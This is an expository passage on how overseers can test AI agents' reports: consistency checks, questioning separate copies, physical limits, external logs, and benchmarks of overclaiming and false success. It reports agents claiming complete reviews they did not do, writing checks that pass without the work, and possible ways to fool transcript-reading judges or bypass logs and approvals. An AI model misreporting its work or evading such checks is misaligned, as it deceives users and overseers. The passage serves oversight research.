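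Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, examined whether consistency indicates accuracy. They wrote ten consistency checks and ran most of their forecasters on 5,000 sets of related questions, drawn from prediction markets and news articles. They also scored the forecasters on questions with known outcomes, using the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower is better. A forecaster failed a check if its answers were at least as inconsistent as giving 50% to an event and 60% to its opposite. The table shows how often OpenAI's o1-mini failed four of the checks, and how closely inconsistency on each check tracked the Brier score across all the forecasters.

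| Check | o1-mini failures, market / news | Correlation with Brier score, market / news |
|---|---|---|
| P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 58% / 52% | 0.60 / −0.36 |
| If A implies B, P(A) ≤ P(B) | 27% / 18% | 0.51 / 0.21 |
| P(A or B) lies within its limits | 48% / 48% | 0.14 / −0.24 |
| P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 41% / 66% | 0.92 / 0.71 |

The last row is the check used in the freight example, and it best predicted accuracy on the market questions. Some of the other checks were nearly useless. Even the strong correlations partly reflect that better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate, so they are more useful for comparing forecasters than for judging a single answer.

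Newer models still give inconsistent answers. Andrews and Sarkar asked 15 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 14 related questions about a share's return the next day, each in a separate session. A bettor could on average have guaranteed a profit against every model, from 0.2% of the money staked against GPT-OSS-120B to 19.9% against Mistral Small 3.2. In one case, GPT-OSS-120B gave probabilities of 40.00% and 38.33% to two neighbouring ranges, but 81.67% to the two combined. Randomness explains little of the inconsistency, since 95% of that model's answers were identical in all five runs.

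How much inconsistency an overseer finds depends heavily on how the questions are asked. When GPT-OSS-120B received all 14 questions at once, its inconsistency almost disappeared. Irrelevant remarks in the prompt, such as a user's gut feeling that the probability was around 70%, could increase inconsistency tenfold. An overseer looking for contradictions should therefore ask related questions in separate sessions, so the model can't adjust one answer to fit another.

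The simplest consistency checks may also be becoming less useful. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) cites an earlier comparison in which GPT-5's probabilities for an event and its opposite summed to one almost perfectly. The paper's own tests covered Jev, a model that returns probabilities instead of text. The sum of Jev's probabilities for "the label is X" and "the label is not X" was off from one by 0.064 on average. When exactly one of three labels could be correct, its probabilities for the three added up to 1.14.

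Making a model's answers consistent doesn't necessarily make them more accurate. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to reconcile a GPT-5.1 forecaster's answers to related questions by reading the reasoning behind each one. This cut inconsistency by 82% to 90% and improved the Brier score, a measure of forecast accuracy, by 9.3%. An untrained model given the same job removed every inconsistency but made the Brier score 4.0% worse.

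### Questioning copies and collaborators separately

*Detecting Deception within Small Groups* (Vernham, Granhag and Mac Giolla, 2016) reviews studies in which lying groups were often as consistent as truthful ones. Liars prepare a story together and repeat it, while truth-tellers reconstruct events from memory and add or lose details each time. Police have long questioned suspects separately on the assumption that liars will contradict one another, and these studies cast doubt on that assumption.

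Unexpected questions can expose inconsistencies between liars' accounts. In one experiment, pairs of people either had lunch together or pretended they had. Interviewers asked them separately what they did in the restaurant, then asked unexpected questions about where they had sat relative to the front door and how long the food had taken. The lying pairs' answers were less consistent than the truthful pairs' answers, but only on the unexpected questions. Vernham and colleagues report that studies of this kind classified truth-tellers and liars correctly in roughly 60% to 100% of cases.

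The benefit of unexpected questions depends on someone comparing the answers afterwards. In *Unanticipated questions can yield unanticipated outcomes in investigative interviews*, Parkhouse and Ormerod (2018) had ten interviewers question 120 people, half of whom had actually carried out an errand across a university campus. Unexpected questions did not help the interviewers judge better than chance at the time, but people who later read the transcripts did better when the questions were unexpected. The questions need not be about minor details. In the surprise repeat interviews reported in *Strategic Interviewing to Detect Deception*, questions about peripheral details exposed inconsistency no better than questions about central ones.

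An overseer can question several copies of an AI agent separately, which police can't do with a suspect. If the harness (the software that runs the agent) saves the agent's state when a job ends, the overseer can start each copy from that point and ask it the same question. Suppose an agent says it read a 90-page contract. The overseer could ask each copy which clause had a different heading style from the rest. If the contract's text is in the saved transcript, the copies can look it up and should agree. If the agent never opened the file, each copy must either admit that it doesn't know or make something up.

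However, copies may invent the same thing. *More than Independent* (2026) cites a finding that two copies of the same model are much more likely than two people to settle on the same answer, and *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) studies how models can converge without communicating, by picking the option that stands out. Two copies that had never been to the restaurant might both say "by the window" if asked where they sat. Related models also share errors. A sensible control is to put the same question to copies that never did the job. If they give the same answer, agreement among the original copies is very weak evidence that the claim is true. The original copies may also agree because the false story is already in the transcript they share.

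Kim, Im and colleagues (2026), in *PICon*, tested how consistent invented identities remain under questioning. They took their method from a declassified CIA report on the Hungarian secret police, whose interrogators asked connected follow-up questions, confronted people with outside facts and made them retell the same events. The team questioned 80 AI personas of eight kinds and 63 real people for 50 turns each, basing every follow-up on earlier answers. When a persona claimed to have taught a course last semester, for example, the questioner asked for the course code and looked it up. At the end, the questioner repeated its opening questions. None of the eight groups of personas matched the real people across the three measures of consistency. But these personas were built to simulate people and had no secret to protect, so a model with a reason to lie might do better.

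An overseer can also reward agents for answers that help predict other agents' answers. In the method of Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, a small "expert" model estimates the probability of one agent's answer before and after reading another agent's:

score = log P(target's answer, given source's answer) − log P(target's answer)

If reading the source raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.5, the source earns log(0.5/0.2), or about 0.92. A lie usually raises the probability less, because honest agents are describing the same world. The expert can be very weak. An expert with 0.135 billion parameters produced a training signal that restored most of the truthfulness an 8-billion-parameter model had lost after being trained to deceive. The method mathematically guarantees that no agent gains by lying alone while the others are honest, but it does not rule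 out a group of agents all changing their story together.

Questioning may also have some deterrent effect. In one test in *Interactive Monitoring* (2026), questioning reduced the share of episodes in which agents completed a hidden side task from 50% to 32%.

### Limits set by the world

A single statement can also claim something impossible. Suppose an agent reports that it sent 120 emails in ten minutes, but the company's mail gateway allows only five a minute. At most 50 can have gone out, so at least 70 did not. The overseer can establish this from the gateway's limit, without a copy of any email.

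The conclusion is sound only if the limit applies and the claim means what it appears to mean. "Sent" might mean that the agent put 120 messages in a queue, which would take 24 minutes to clear. The agent might also have used a second gateway, or sent one message to 120 people. If the agent could change the gateway's settings, the limit isn't independent of it. If the agent had claimed 45 emails, the limit would not have shown whether it sent any.

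Programmers use similar limits to catch false claims about speed. The coding agents in *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026) sometimes reported that they had made a program for graphics chips more than 1,000 times faster. Such a program could store its results on the first run, return them afterwards, and still pass the correctness checks. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) describes a system that calculates the shortest time the hardware could need and treats any faster result as suspect. For example, if a chip can read at most three terabytes a second, a program that has to read six gigabytes needs at least two milliseconds. A reported time of 0.1 milliseconds means the program skipped work or the measurement was wrong. A program that cheats but stays above two milliseconds would pass this test, so the system also has a language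 model review whether the code does the expected work.

Accounts supply stricter constraints, because they fix an exact figure instead of a limit:

opening stock + deliveries − dispatches = closing stock

If a warehouse agent reports 400 pallets at the start of the week, 250 received and 380 dispatched, the warehouse should have 270 left. If the agent reports 310 left, at least one of the four numbers is wrong. A careful liar can make the sum work by reporting 40 extra pallets received. But those deliveries would need suppliers, invoices and lorries, which other companies have records of.

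### Forecasts that later events settle

No record can verify the freight agent's forecast for Friday today, but by Saturday the port's arrivals log will show whether the goods came. To check the forecast against the log, the overseer has to save the forecast beforehand, along with the deadline, the exact meaning of "arrive" and which log will be used. Otherwise the agent can reinterpret its forecast afterward.

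A single result can be a reason for suspicion, but it is far from proof. Suppose the agent says the goods have a 90% chance of arriving on time, and they arrive late. If the agent is well informed and honest, this should happen one time in ten. If it is well informed but privately estimated 60% and exaggerated, this should happen four times in ten. The delay is four times as likely if the agent exaggerated as it is if the agent was honest.

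Many forecasts give clearer evidence than a few. If an agent says 90% ten times and is right seven times, bad luck could explain it, since an honest forecaster would get seven or fewer right about 7% of the time. If it says 90% a hundred times and is right only 70 times, bad luck is not a plausible explanation. Its Brier score would be 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, the same as for a forecaster who always said 50%. Had it said 70% each time, it would have scored 0.21. Researchers use the Brier score because it rewards agents for stating the probability they actually expect.

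In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, Ding, Guo and Xu (2026) had four models give probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss before each of the tournament's 104 matches, producing 416 forecasts. All the matches took place after the models' training data ended, so no model could have memorised a result.

The arithmetic holds only if the events are independent. A hundred forecasts about ships that all depend on one port may amount to little more than a single forecast about whether the dockworkers strike. Forecasts can change what happens. If the agent predicts that a supplier will fail and the overseer cancels the contract, nobody learns whether it would have failed. An agent could also make 99 honest forecasts and lie about the one shipment that matters.

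Some outcomes arrive too late to help check a forecaster now. Paleka and colleagues published 3,000 consistency checks on questions that resolve in 2028, so researchers can test forecasters now and compare the results with events later.

### The cost of keeping a false story straight

Fluri and colleagues suggest that consistency tests could expose lies, but they say this assumes that it is easier to be consistent when telling the truth. That assumption is reasonable because an honest agent with an accurate record of its work can answer from that record, while a liar has to make each new answer fit all the earlier ones. A capable deceiver might manage this, but it gets harder as statements accumulate. Ten statements form 45 pairs that might conflict, and 50 form 1,225.

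But an AI agent, unlike a human suspect, can reread everything it has said, which makes it much easier to keep a lie consistent. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) reports that models of the time struggled to carry out complex deception without spelling out their intentions in their reasoning. Stronger models may not have that problem.

Unexpected questions still make deception harder, because a model has to identify which answers need to match. When Fluri and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to work out the opposite of each question before answering, its large failures on opposites fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but its failures on reworded questions rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. Similarly, Paleka and colleagues used a program that adjusted forecasts to satisfy one check at a time, and the gains didn't carry over reliably to other checks. Yuan and colleagues trained a reconciling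 model that improved several kinds of consistency at once, but it received all the related questions together. A deceptive model that received questions one at a time, in separate sessions, would have to guess what was coming.

A deceptive AI could also avoid contradicting itself by declining to answer. It might say "I have no record of that", but an honest agent whose transcript has been cut short may say the same. In *Strategic Interviewing to Detect Deception*, human liars gave more evasive answers than truth-tellers. Kim and colleagues count evasions against a persona's score for this reason, and an overseer should note them too.

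Consistency checks are weakest against a small lie. An agent that invents one phone call from a customs officer has few details to keep consistent. The overseer can make the agent add details by asking for the officer's name, the number the call came from and the reference for the approval. The agent may invent all three without contradicting itself, but the customs office can look up the reference.

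## Comparing an agent's report with what it did

Most of an agent's work passes through software that keeps records. Suppose the freight agent reports that it emailed all twelve suppliers about the new delivery dates. The overseer can check whether it tried to send the emails by reading its transcript, the stored sequence of its messages, tool calls and tool results. The overseer can also check the company's mail gateway log to see whether the emails went out.

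Suppose the gateway shows nine messages, not twelve. If the transcript also shows nine send commands, the agent has reported work it did not do, which researchers call overclaiming. If the transcript shows twelve send commands, the agent tried to send all twelve emails but three never went out. Either way, the report looks like a false success, which is a claim that a task is complete when the state of the environment shows it is not. But one message can go to several suppliers, so the overseer needs the list of recipients as well as the count.

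The tool results also help distinguish deception from an honest mistake. If three of the twelve commands returned errors, the agent reported success despite having evidence of failure. If all twelve returned "accepted", its false report was an honest mistake.

An overseer needs to compare a report with both the agent's actions and their outcome, because a report can match one and not the other. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed a branch and reported "Done". The report matched its actions, but the agent had pushed a new branch to the main repository, while the pull request it was supposed to update was tracking a different branch in the contributor's own copy. The opposite happens when an agent says it tested its code but didn't, and the code works anyway. As *Knowing When to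 Stop* (2026) points out, passing an outside test later cannot show what the agent verified during its run.

### Whether the agent did the work

The most detailed test of overclaiming is OverclaimBench, which Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*. It gives agents five file-review jobs: a security audit of a billing service (100 files), an infrastructure review (100), a decision on whether to release a payments service (221), a check of mathematical proofs (240) and a sprint-planning brief drawn from a software team's backlog (519). The team planted one to four defects in each set. The prompts asked agents to say how they had scoped the review and put no pressure on them to lie. Even the largest set fitted within the context window of every commercial model tested.

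Twelve models attempted each job 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code reviews, which left 1,140 runs. A program searched each transcript for lines that appear in only one file. If one such line had reached the agent, or a subagent working for it, the program counted that file as "touched". The rule is lenient because a 300-line file counts as touched even if the agent saw only one such line in a search result.

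Even so, agents left at least one file untouched in 774 runs (67.9%). In 409 of those, the agent explicitly claimed a complete review, and in another 213 it didn't mention the gap. Smyth and colleagues call both kinds of report misleading. Such reports occurred in 80.4% of the incomplete runs, and the rate ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna.

Some of the claims were false. Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of the 240 proofs but reported reading all of them in full. Other claims were true but misleading. GPT-5.6 Terra correctly said it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules", but it had read nothing from 85 of them. In one run, Opus 5 honestly reported that it had read 74 of the 240 proofs line by line, and it named the largest group it had not read.

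The planted defects show what this could cost a user:

| Run | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|
| Touched every file | 342 of 1,055 (32.4%) |
| Skipped files and claimed a complete review | 720 of 1,237 (58.2%) |
| Skipped files and didn't mention it | 273 of 650 (42.0%) |
| Skipped files and admitted it | 367 of 478 (76.8%) |

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that touched every file. They missed defects because they hadn't read all the evidence. Agents reported 83.2% of the defects for which they had seen all the evidence, and 1.8% of the others. Agents that admitted gaps missed even more, but their users knew to look again. The totals pool five jobs of unequal difficulty, so part of the 1.8-fold difference may reflect which jobs agents tended to leave unfinished.

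The program worked out which files each agent had touched. An AI judge, Claude Opus 4.8, then compared that list with the agent's final reply and saved report, and decided whether the agent had admitted that it hadn't read every file, left this out or claimed to have read everything. The judge also decided whether the reply identified each planted defect. When the team repeated the first judgment eight times for each incomplete run, the judge gave the same answer all eight times in 705 of 774 cases. This shows that the judge is consistent, but not that it is right. Still, comparing "I read all 240 files" with a list of unopened files is easy, and most of the disagreements were between the two kinds of misleading report.

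The lenient rule misses some false claims. In 17.8% of the runs that touched every file, the agent read less than half of the lines. GPT-5.6 Sol read 57% of the lines in the proofs and said it had read all 240, and the benchmark counted this as a complete review. But Smyth and colleagues made the jobs demanding because simpler sets of files did not reliably produce the behaviour, and they refined them mainly by testing Claude Opus, so the 67.9% applies to long, tedious reviews, not to agents' work in general. In the small code repositories used by *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026), most of the 14 agent set-ups never took a shortcut and then reported the job done in any of their 12 runs, and the worst two did so twice.

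A transcript can show that text reached the agent, but not that the agent checked it. Smyth and colleagues asked a model to sign off a single proof containing a planted error, and in some runs it approved the proof. In its reports from those runs, the model restated the faulty step in its correct form, as though the file had contained it, and claimed to have checked the argument line by line. A planted error tests such a claim better than a transcript does.

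Requiring agents to delegate part of the work helped more than Smyth and colleagues' headline suggests. In a further 1,200 runs with six models, they either required or banned subagents. Requiring them raised the share of planted defects reported from 49.9% to 69.6%. Far fewer reviews were incomplete, so the share of all runs that ended in a misleading report fell from 46% to about 31%. Among the reviews that were still incomplete, however, the misleading share rose from 80.7% to 93.8%, which the team presents as a failure to improve honesty. An overseer would therefore have even less reason to expect an incomplete review to come with a warning.

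### Evidence from real coding sessions and from developers

How often agents misreport their work in ordinary use is harder to establish. Smyth and colleagues cite an analysis by Tang and colleagues of 20,574 real coding sessions. Inaccurate self-reports accounted for 22.58% of the episodes where an agent went against what the developer wanted, not 22.58% of all sessions. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) write in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* that most of the episodes in Tang's analysis made extra work for users and reduced their trust but did no lasting damage.

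Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared the agent's plan, its final report and the log of its tool calls in each of 5,851 coding sessions. To make these records comparable, they translated all three into six types of action. This works at scale, but such broad categories may hide a false number. If an agent read one file and reported reading 240, its report and its log would still show the same type of action.

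*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* looked at individual claims and found that 235 of the false ones (69.3%) overstated what the work had achieved. In the largest group, 110 claims, agents presented unfinished work as complete. In another 71, they promised that the code would handle a situation it did not, and in 56 they treated a partial step or narrow test as proof that the whole thing worked. One agent said a program should "start normally" even though the test had not used the program's actual services.

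*PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation* (2026) rechecked ten fixes that agents in a working system had reported, by looking for the named code and the place that calls it. Four of the ten failed. In two of the four, the agent had given the wrong location, so the fix may have existed elsewhere. With only ten claims, the study is more useful for its method than for its failure rate.

Admissions of failure seem much more reliable than claims of success. *AgentSWE* (2026) had agents build other agents, then compared the builders' final reports with their transcripts, the delivered files and the feedback they had received. These records contradicted nine reports of completion and none of the 21 reports of partial completion or failure. One builder said its web-research agent was complete and every citation worked, one round after being told that no citations matched. An overseer with limited time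 can therefore concentrate on reports of success, at least while agents have no reason to fake failure.

Developers now measure this themselves. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic reports scores for "false completion claims" in the system cards (safety documents published with a model) for its Claude 5 models. In the Opus 5 card, Anthropic acknowledges that the model can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists overclaiming success among the misaligned behaviours found in coding traffic. These measures help in comparing models, but an overseer can't use them to check whether the twelve emails went out.

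The problem may come partly from training. In 2025 the research group Transluce investigated a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 that claimed to have taken actions it never took. OpenAI attributed the false claims to graders that rewarded attempts for looking successful, and reported reducing them by training on impossible tasks and rewarding honest admissions. On OverclaimBench, 93.6% of the incomplete reviews by the later GPT-5.6 models were misleading. The remedy clearly didn't remove the problem, but this result can't show whether it helped, because o3 never took the same test.

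### Whether the work took effect

A transcript may show that an agent requested a refund, but the payment database shows whether the customer got one. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) compared agents' claims with the final state of the environment in two public benchmarks. In tau2-bench, agents serve simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a telecoms company, and a program checks whether each task ends in the right state. Advani examined 9,876 runs by eight model families. For the failed runs, a program searched the agent's last message for claims of success, using phrases such as "successfully" and "all set", and for admissions of failure, using phrases such as "I cannot". Human labels agreed with the program's on 91.5% of a sample of 200.

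In AppWorld, agents use simulated email, payment and shopping apps, and record "success" or "fail" in a database when they finish. Advani left out runs that recorded nothing and two agent designs that always recorded success. All 1,879 remaining runs had failed.

| Setting | Failed runs | False success | Admitted failure | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
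| Telecoms | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |
| AppWorld | 1,879 | 76% | 24% | none |

These are shares of failed runs, so they don't give the chance that a claim of success is false. On tau2-bench, 8,146 runs succeeded and 616 were false successes. If every successful run also ended with a claim of success, about 7% of all success claims were false. The share of failed tau2-bench runs that were false successes was 13% for GPT-5.2 and 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. In its written reasoning, Qwen tended to explain why an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

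The 3% in telecoms may point to a remedy. In the airline and retail tasks, only the agent can change the environment. In telecoms, the simulated customer can also change it and check the result, so the customer may expose a false claim at once. This might discourage agents from claiming success too early, or make them notice the failure.

However, the comparison doesn't establish that the second party caused the low rate. Only one of the three settings has a customer who can check the result, and it produced just 15 false successes. Its tasks also differ, since fixing a device is not much like issuing a refund. The phrase lists may suit refunds and bookings better than troubleshooting, which would lower the count. Advani presents the effect as a hypothesis. A proper test would run the same tasks with and without such a customer.

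Newer agents still make false claims of success. In *RUIBench*, Bai, Zeng and colleagues (2026) had agents control robots, then independently checked the physical outcome. In simulation, Claude Code with Opus 5.5 claimed completion at the end of 82.1% of its failed episodes, and Codex with GPT-6 Astra did so in 70.9%. In most of the false claims the team analysed, the agent had not looked again before declaring success.

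*CodeActionBench* (Lyu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), another robot benchmark, found much lower rates of false success claims. GPT-6 Astra with Codex falsely claimed success in three of 20 failed attempts (15.0%), and Opus 5 did so in 34.2% or 26.8%, depending on the harness. Many other failed attempts reached a time or tool-call limit before the agent made any claim. The two benchmarks differ in both their tasks and how agents report. CodeActionBench requires an explicit yes or no on whether the task succeeded, while RUIBench gives agents separate commands for completing the task and giving up. Neither study tested whether the reporting format affects how often agents make false claims, but an overseer could easily try asking for a yes or no.

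In business software, too, an action can be valid without completing the task. Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* gives the example of a traveller who asks an agent to add a quiet-room preference to a hotel booking. The agent could make a valid change to the wrong booking. ThinkingBox, described in *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026), therefore checks the databases after each run. It accepts any route to the correct final state and rejects runs that leave a change out, make a wrong one or make an extra one. Many failed runs made valid changes and ended without errors, so an overseer who looked only for error messages would have missed them.

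An agent's past success is also weak evidence about its next report, so an overseer who has verified one refund can't assume the next one went through. Across 507 tasks with 20 attempts each, Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of attempts but succeeded in all 20 attempts on only 47.5% of tasks. For Kimi K3, the figures were 57.4% and 17.6%.

### AI judges that read only the conversation

Checking a database takes some engineering, so companies often ask another language model to read the transcript and decide whether the agent succeeded. Advani tested five such judges with five prompts on tau2-bench and measured their performance by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Here, AUROC is the probability that a judge gives a randomly chosen false success a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen real success. A judge that guesses scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1.

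The highest score from any judge was 0.64, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached when Advani removed the agent's closing message. At that score, the judge rated the real success as more suspicious in about 36 of every 100 pairs. Giving Sonnet the full task specification didn't help.

Confident language was part of the reason. Advani also compared the judges' ratings of false successes with their ratings of admitted failures. All of these runs had failed, so an ideal judge would rate both groups as equally suspicious and score about 0.5 on this comparison. The judges scored between 0.18 and 0.30, so they usually rated the admitted failures as more suspicious.

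The AppWorld result is weak evidence about the judges, because the test contained only false successes and admitted failures, with no real successes. Advani counts the best AUROC there, 0.54, as another failure by the judges, but a perfect judge would also have scored about 0.5. The tau2-bench results are stronger evidence, though they come from models released in 2024 and 2025, so current models may do better.

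A much simpler program did better on tau2-bench. It learned which words and word pairs tend to appear in false successes, and scored about 0.83 on tasks outside its training data. If reviewers could examine 10% of the runs, the program's selection would include 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge's. Half of the runs it flagged would be false alarms. Because it relies on wording, its score fell below 0.70 when Advani trained it on airline conversations and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse. Rewriting admissions of failure in a confident style changed the verdicts of both the detectors and the judges in roughly 20% to 25% of cases. An agent could also change its wording to avoid detection. The program is useful for choosing which runs reviewers should check against the database first.

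Judges do better when they can see the outcome. Bai and colleagues gave a fresh model the final camera images that the robot agents had already received. It recognised the failure in 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9% of Codex's. For Codex, the judge was the same underlying model that had made the claims. Because these figures cover only false claims, a judge that rejected everything would have scored 100%, and the figures don't show how often this judge would reject good work.

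The evidence also has to be complete. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026) gave agents and AI verifiers two versions of the same tool results, one of which left out an important disclosure. In one case, the shortened version reported 20 documents from 1920. The agent gave a wrong answer about how many such documents the archive held, and the verifier accepted it because both had relied on the same text. When verifiers saw the disclosures, they reversed their verdicts in most cases.

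### Letting only a check mark a task as done

An overseer can prevent an agent from declaring success at all, instead of checking its claim afterwards. *Goal-Autopilot* (Deng, 2026) describes a system that does this. A language model first turns the goal into a series of steps, each with a check that a computer can run. The system then works through the steps, starting a fresh session each time, and runs the check before moving on. It marks the task as done only after every check has passed. If a step keeps failing, the system stops and records that it is stuck.

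Deng proves a "no false success" theorem for this design, with three assumptions:

- **Sound checks.** If a check passes, the condition it tests for really holds.
- **Enforcement.** The system can't reach "done" unless the checks have actually run and passed.
- **Coverage.** If all the conditions hold, the goal has been met.

The proof takes one line:

done → every check passed → every condition holds → the goal is met

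Enforcement establishes the first arrow, soundness the second, and coverage the third. None of these steps relies on the agent's confidence. A check that wrongly passes can produce a false success, but the only effect of one that wrongly fails is to stop the system unnecessarily.

For the freight agent, the check might search the gateway's log for a message to each of the twelve suppliers. The check would be unsound if the gateway logged messages before trying to send them. Enforcement would fail if the agent could edit the file that records the task's status. Coverage would fail if the emails went out with the wrong delivery dates.

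Deng compared the system with two others on 70 programming tasks, running each system 1,050 times. Deng's system falsely declared success in 0.95% of runs, compared with 8.10% for Reflexion, which has agents reflect on their mistakes, and 25.05% for StateFlow, which also divides work into steps but doesn't require a check to pass before declaring success. Nearly all the improvement came from SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs. On the smaller programming tasks, the three systems did not clearly differ.

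Deng's system misled users far less often than StateFlow, but it solved none of the bugs in 750 runs on SWE-bench Lite, with ten minutes allowed for each. It declared success in five runs, falsely each time, and stopped without claiming success in the other 745. Most of those stops happened before the agent had done any work, because a preliminary audit rejected the plan.

Deng added that audit after earlier tests in which the checks didn't match the goal. In one, a weak model had to create a file called hello.py but wrote checks for hellopy.py. In another, the program had to reject several kinds of dangerous file path, but the model wrote a single check that the program raised an error. The agent passed that check with one line of code, which followed the enforcement rule but didn't complete the task. The audit compares the wording of the goal with the checks, and it caught these cases.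 However, it also blocked two tasks that the system had previously solved, and it can miss a plan that uses all the right words but doesn't test what the goal requires.

In the larger comparison, all ten of the system's false successes came from the strongest of the three models. Deng attributes this to the weaker models being unable to write code plausible enough to pass. If so, this kind of gate may offer less protection as models improve, particularly when a model writes the checks for its own work.

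Other evidence also weighs against letting agents write the checks. Turing, a company that sells services to AI developers, analysed failures on Terminal-Bench 3, a test of command-line work. In 65.4% of those failures, the agent had run its own checks, read them as passing and declared success. Agents ran checks about equally often when they succeeded (76.4%) and when they failed (76.8%). Checks written by others can also miss failures, because agents sometimes satisfy a test without doing the task. NIST, the US standards institute, found several examples in its own agent benchmarks.

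Checking every step may not be enough. Bai and colleagues added automatic checks on whether a robot had grasped and placed each object. When the checks reported failed actions to the agent, the share of failed episodes in which it claimed completion fell from 87.5% to 81.2%. Automatic retries lowered the share to 75.0%, but the robots did not complete more tasks. A robot can place each domino successfully but leave them too far apart to knock each other over.

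A good check therefore tests the final result, and the overseer should write it before the agent starts. For the emails, the overseer would list the twelve addresses and the correct delivery dates, then look for both in the messages the gateway sent. A check that only counted twelve outgoing messages would pass even if the agent had sent them all to itself.

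## Why it matters who wrote the record

The gateway's log is good evidence about the twelve emails because neither the agent nor its harness wrote it. The transcript is weaker evidence because the harness usually writes it, and the team responsible for the agent usually runs the harness. A transcript can therefore leave out an email that the team wants to hide, or one that a software fault dropped, and still look complete.

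Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, work out what follows from this. They start from the rules for assurance engagements, in which an independent accountant gives an opinion on a company's statement. By their definition, a claim about an agent is auditable if the auditor can obtain the records and the company has fixed four things before anyone reaches a verdict:

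- the policy the agent is supposed to follow
- the scope, such as which actions and which period the claim covers
- the records that would settle the claim, and who writes each of them
- the decision rule that turns those records into a verdict

"A person approves every external email" does not meet this definition. If a company later found an email nobody had approved, it could decide that a click in the agent's own window counted as approval, or that the claim never covered that kind of email. It couldn't do either if it had fixed all four things in advance.

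### Two histories with the same log

Suppose the claim is that every email the agent sent in March had a valid approval, and the only record is the log kept by the agent's own team. Here are two possible histories of that month:

| | History 1 | History 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Emails the agent sent | a, b | a, b, c |
| Emails with an approval | a, b | a, b |
| Emails in the agent's log | a, b | a, b |
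| The claim is | true | false |

In the second history, the log leaves out email c. An auditor reads the log and applies a rule that returns "supported", "contradicted" or "undecidable". Zhao and colleagues call a rule sound if it returns "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when it is false. The log is the same in both histories, so the rule must return the same verdict for both. Since "supported" would be wrong in the second history and "contradicted" in the first, a sound rule can only return "undecidable".

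A more skilled auditor would do no better, because the text is the same whether the claim is true or false. The argument also applies to any log that only the agent's team writes. In any month in which the claim is true, if there had been one more email, unapproved and left out of the log, the claim would be false but the log would be the same. So no sound rule based only on such a log can return "supported".

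An outside record doesn't help if the agent can get around it. If the agent can also send messages through a supplier's web form, an unapproved message could go out that way without appearing in the gateway's log. To support the agent's claim, the records therefore need coverage, meaning that no relevant event could have happened without appearing in them. Financial auditors test for this by starting from outside evidence, such as third-party confirmations, and tracing it into the company's books.

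"Undecidable" is a strict standard, since a sound rule must never be wrong. A log from a team with no reason to hide anything still makes the claim more likely to be true, even though it can't prove it.

### Why one exception is enough

Contradicting the March claim takes much less evidence. Suppose the gateway's log shows that the agent sent email c, and a complete log of approvals, kept by a separate authorization server, shows no approval for that email. Then the agent sent c without approval in every history that fits these records, so the claim is false even if thousands of other emails were approved.

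This contradiction also depends on a complete record, because a missing approval proves nothing if the server loses some entries. An incomplete record can still contradict other claims. For example, "The agent emailed nobody outside the company" is false if the gateway recorded even one message from the agent to an outside address.

The asymmetry applies to claims about every action or about no action, and it reverses for a claim that something happened. If the freight agent says it emailed Norvale, one gateway entry with the right recipient supports the claim, and the overseer needs a complete gateway log to contradict it. "I emailed all twelve suppliers" is twelve such claims. Before treating a missing entry as evidence that an event didn't happen, the overseer should therefore ask whether the entry would certainly be there if it had.

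These results rest on several assumptions, and each can fail.

Zhao and colleagues assume that the agent's team may leave actions out of the agent's log but never invents any. This is reasonable when checking for hidden misconduct, since few teams would invent a violation of their own. It is a poor assumption when checking reports of completed work, because agents often report work they did not do. If the log may contain invented actions, it can't show whether an email was actually sent.

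These checks also assume that the independent writer is accurate and outside the control of the team that runs the agent. If that team also administers the gateway, or the agent holds the administrator's password, the two logs effectively have one writer. Accidental errors in the gateway's log would also break the assumption.

Finally, they assume that an approval recorded for a signed-in account came from the account's holder. An agent that works inside the user's browser may be able to press "approve" itself. The server would then correctly record that the approval came from the user's account, even though the user didn't give it.

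Even if every assumption holds, the proofs establish only necessary conditions for support. An overseer would also need something like a gateway that no email can bypass.

### Five findings about the March emails

Zhao and colleagues apply the definition to an invented case. A company's policy requires the user to approve a grant on the authorization server before its AI agent sends an external email with an attachment. The grant must name the recipient and include a hash of the attachment, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes. The company claims its agent complied throughout March.

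| Evidence | Finding | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's list of tools and its approval settings | March claim undecidable | Settings do not record what the agent sent |
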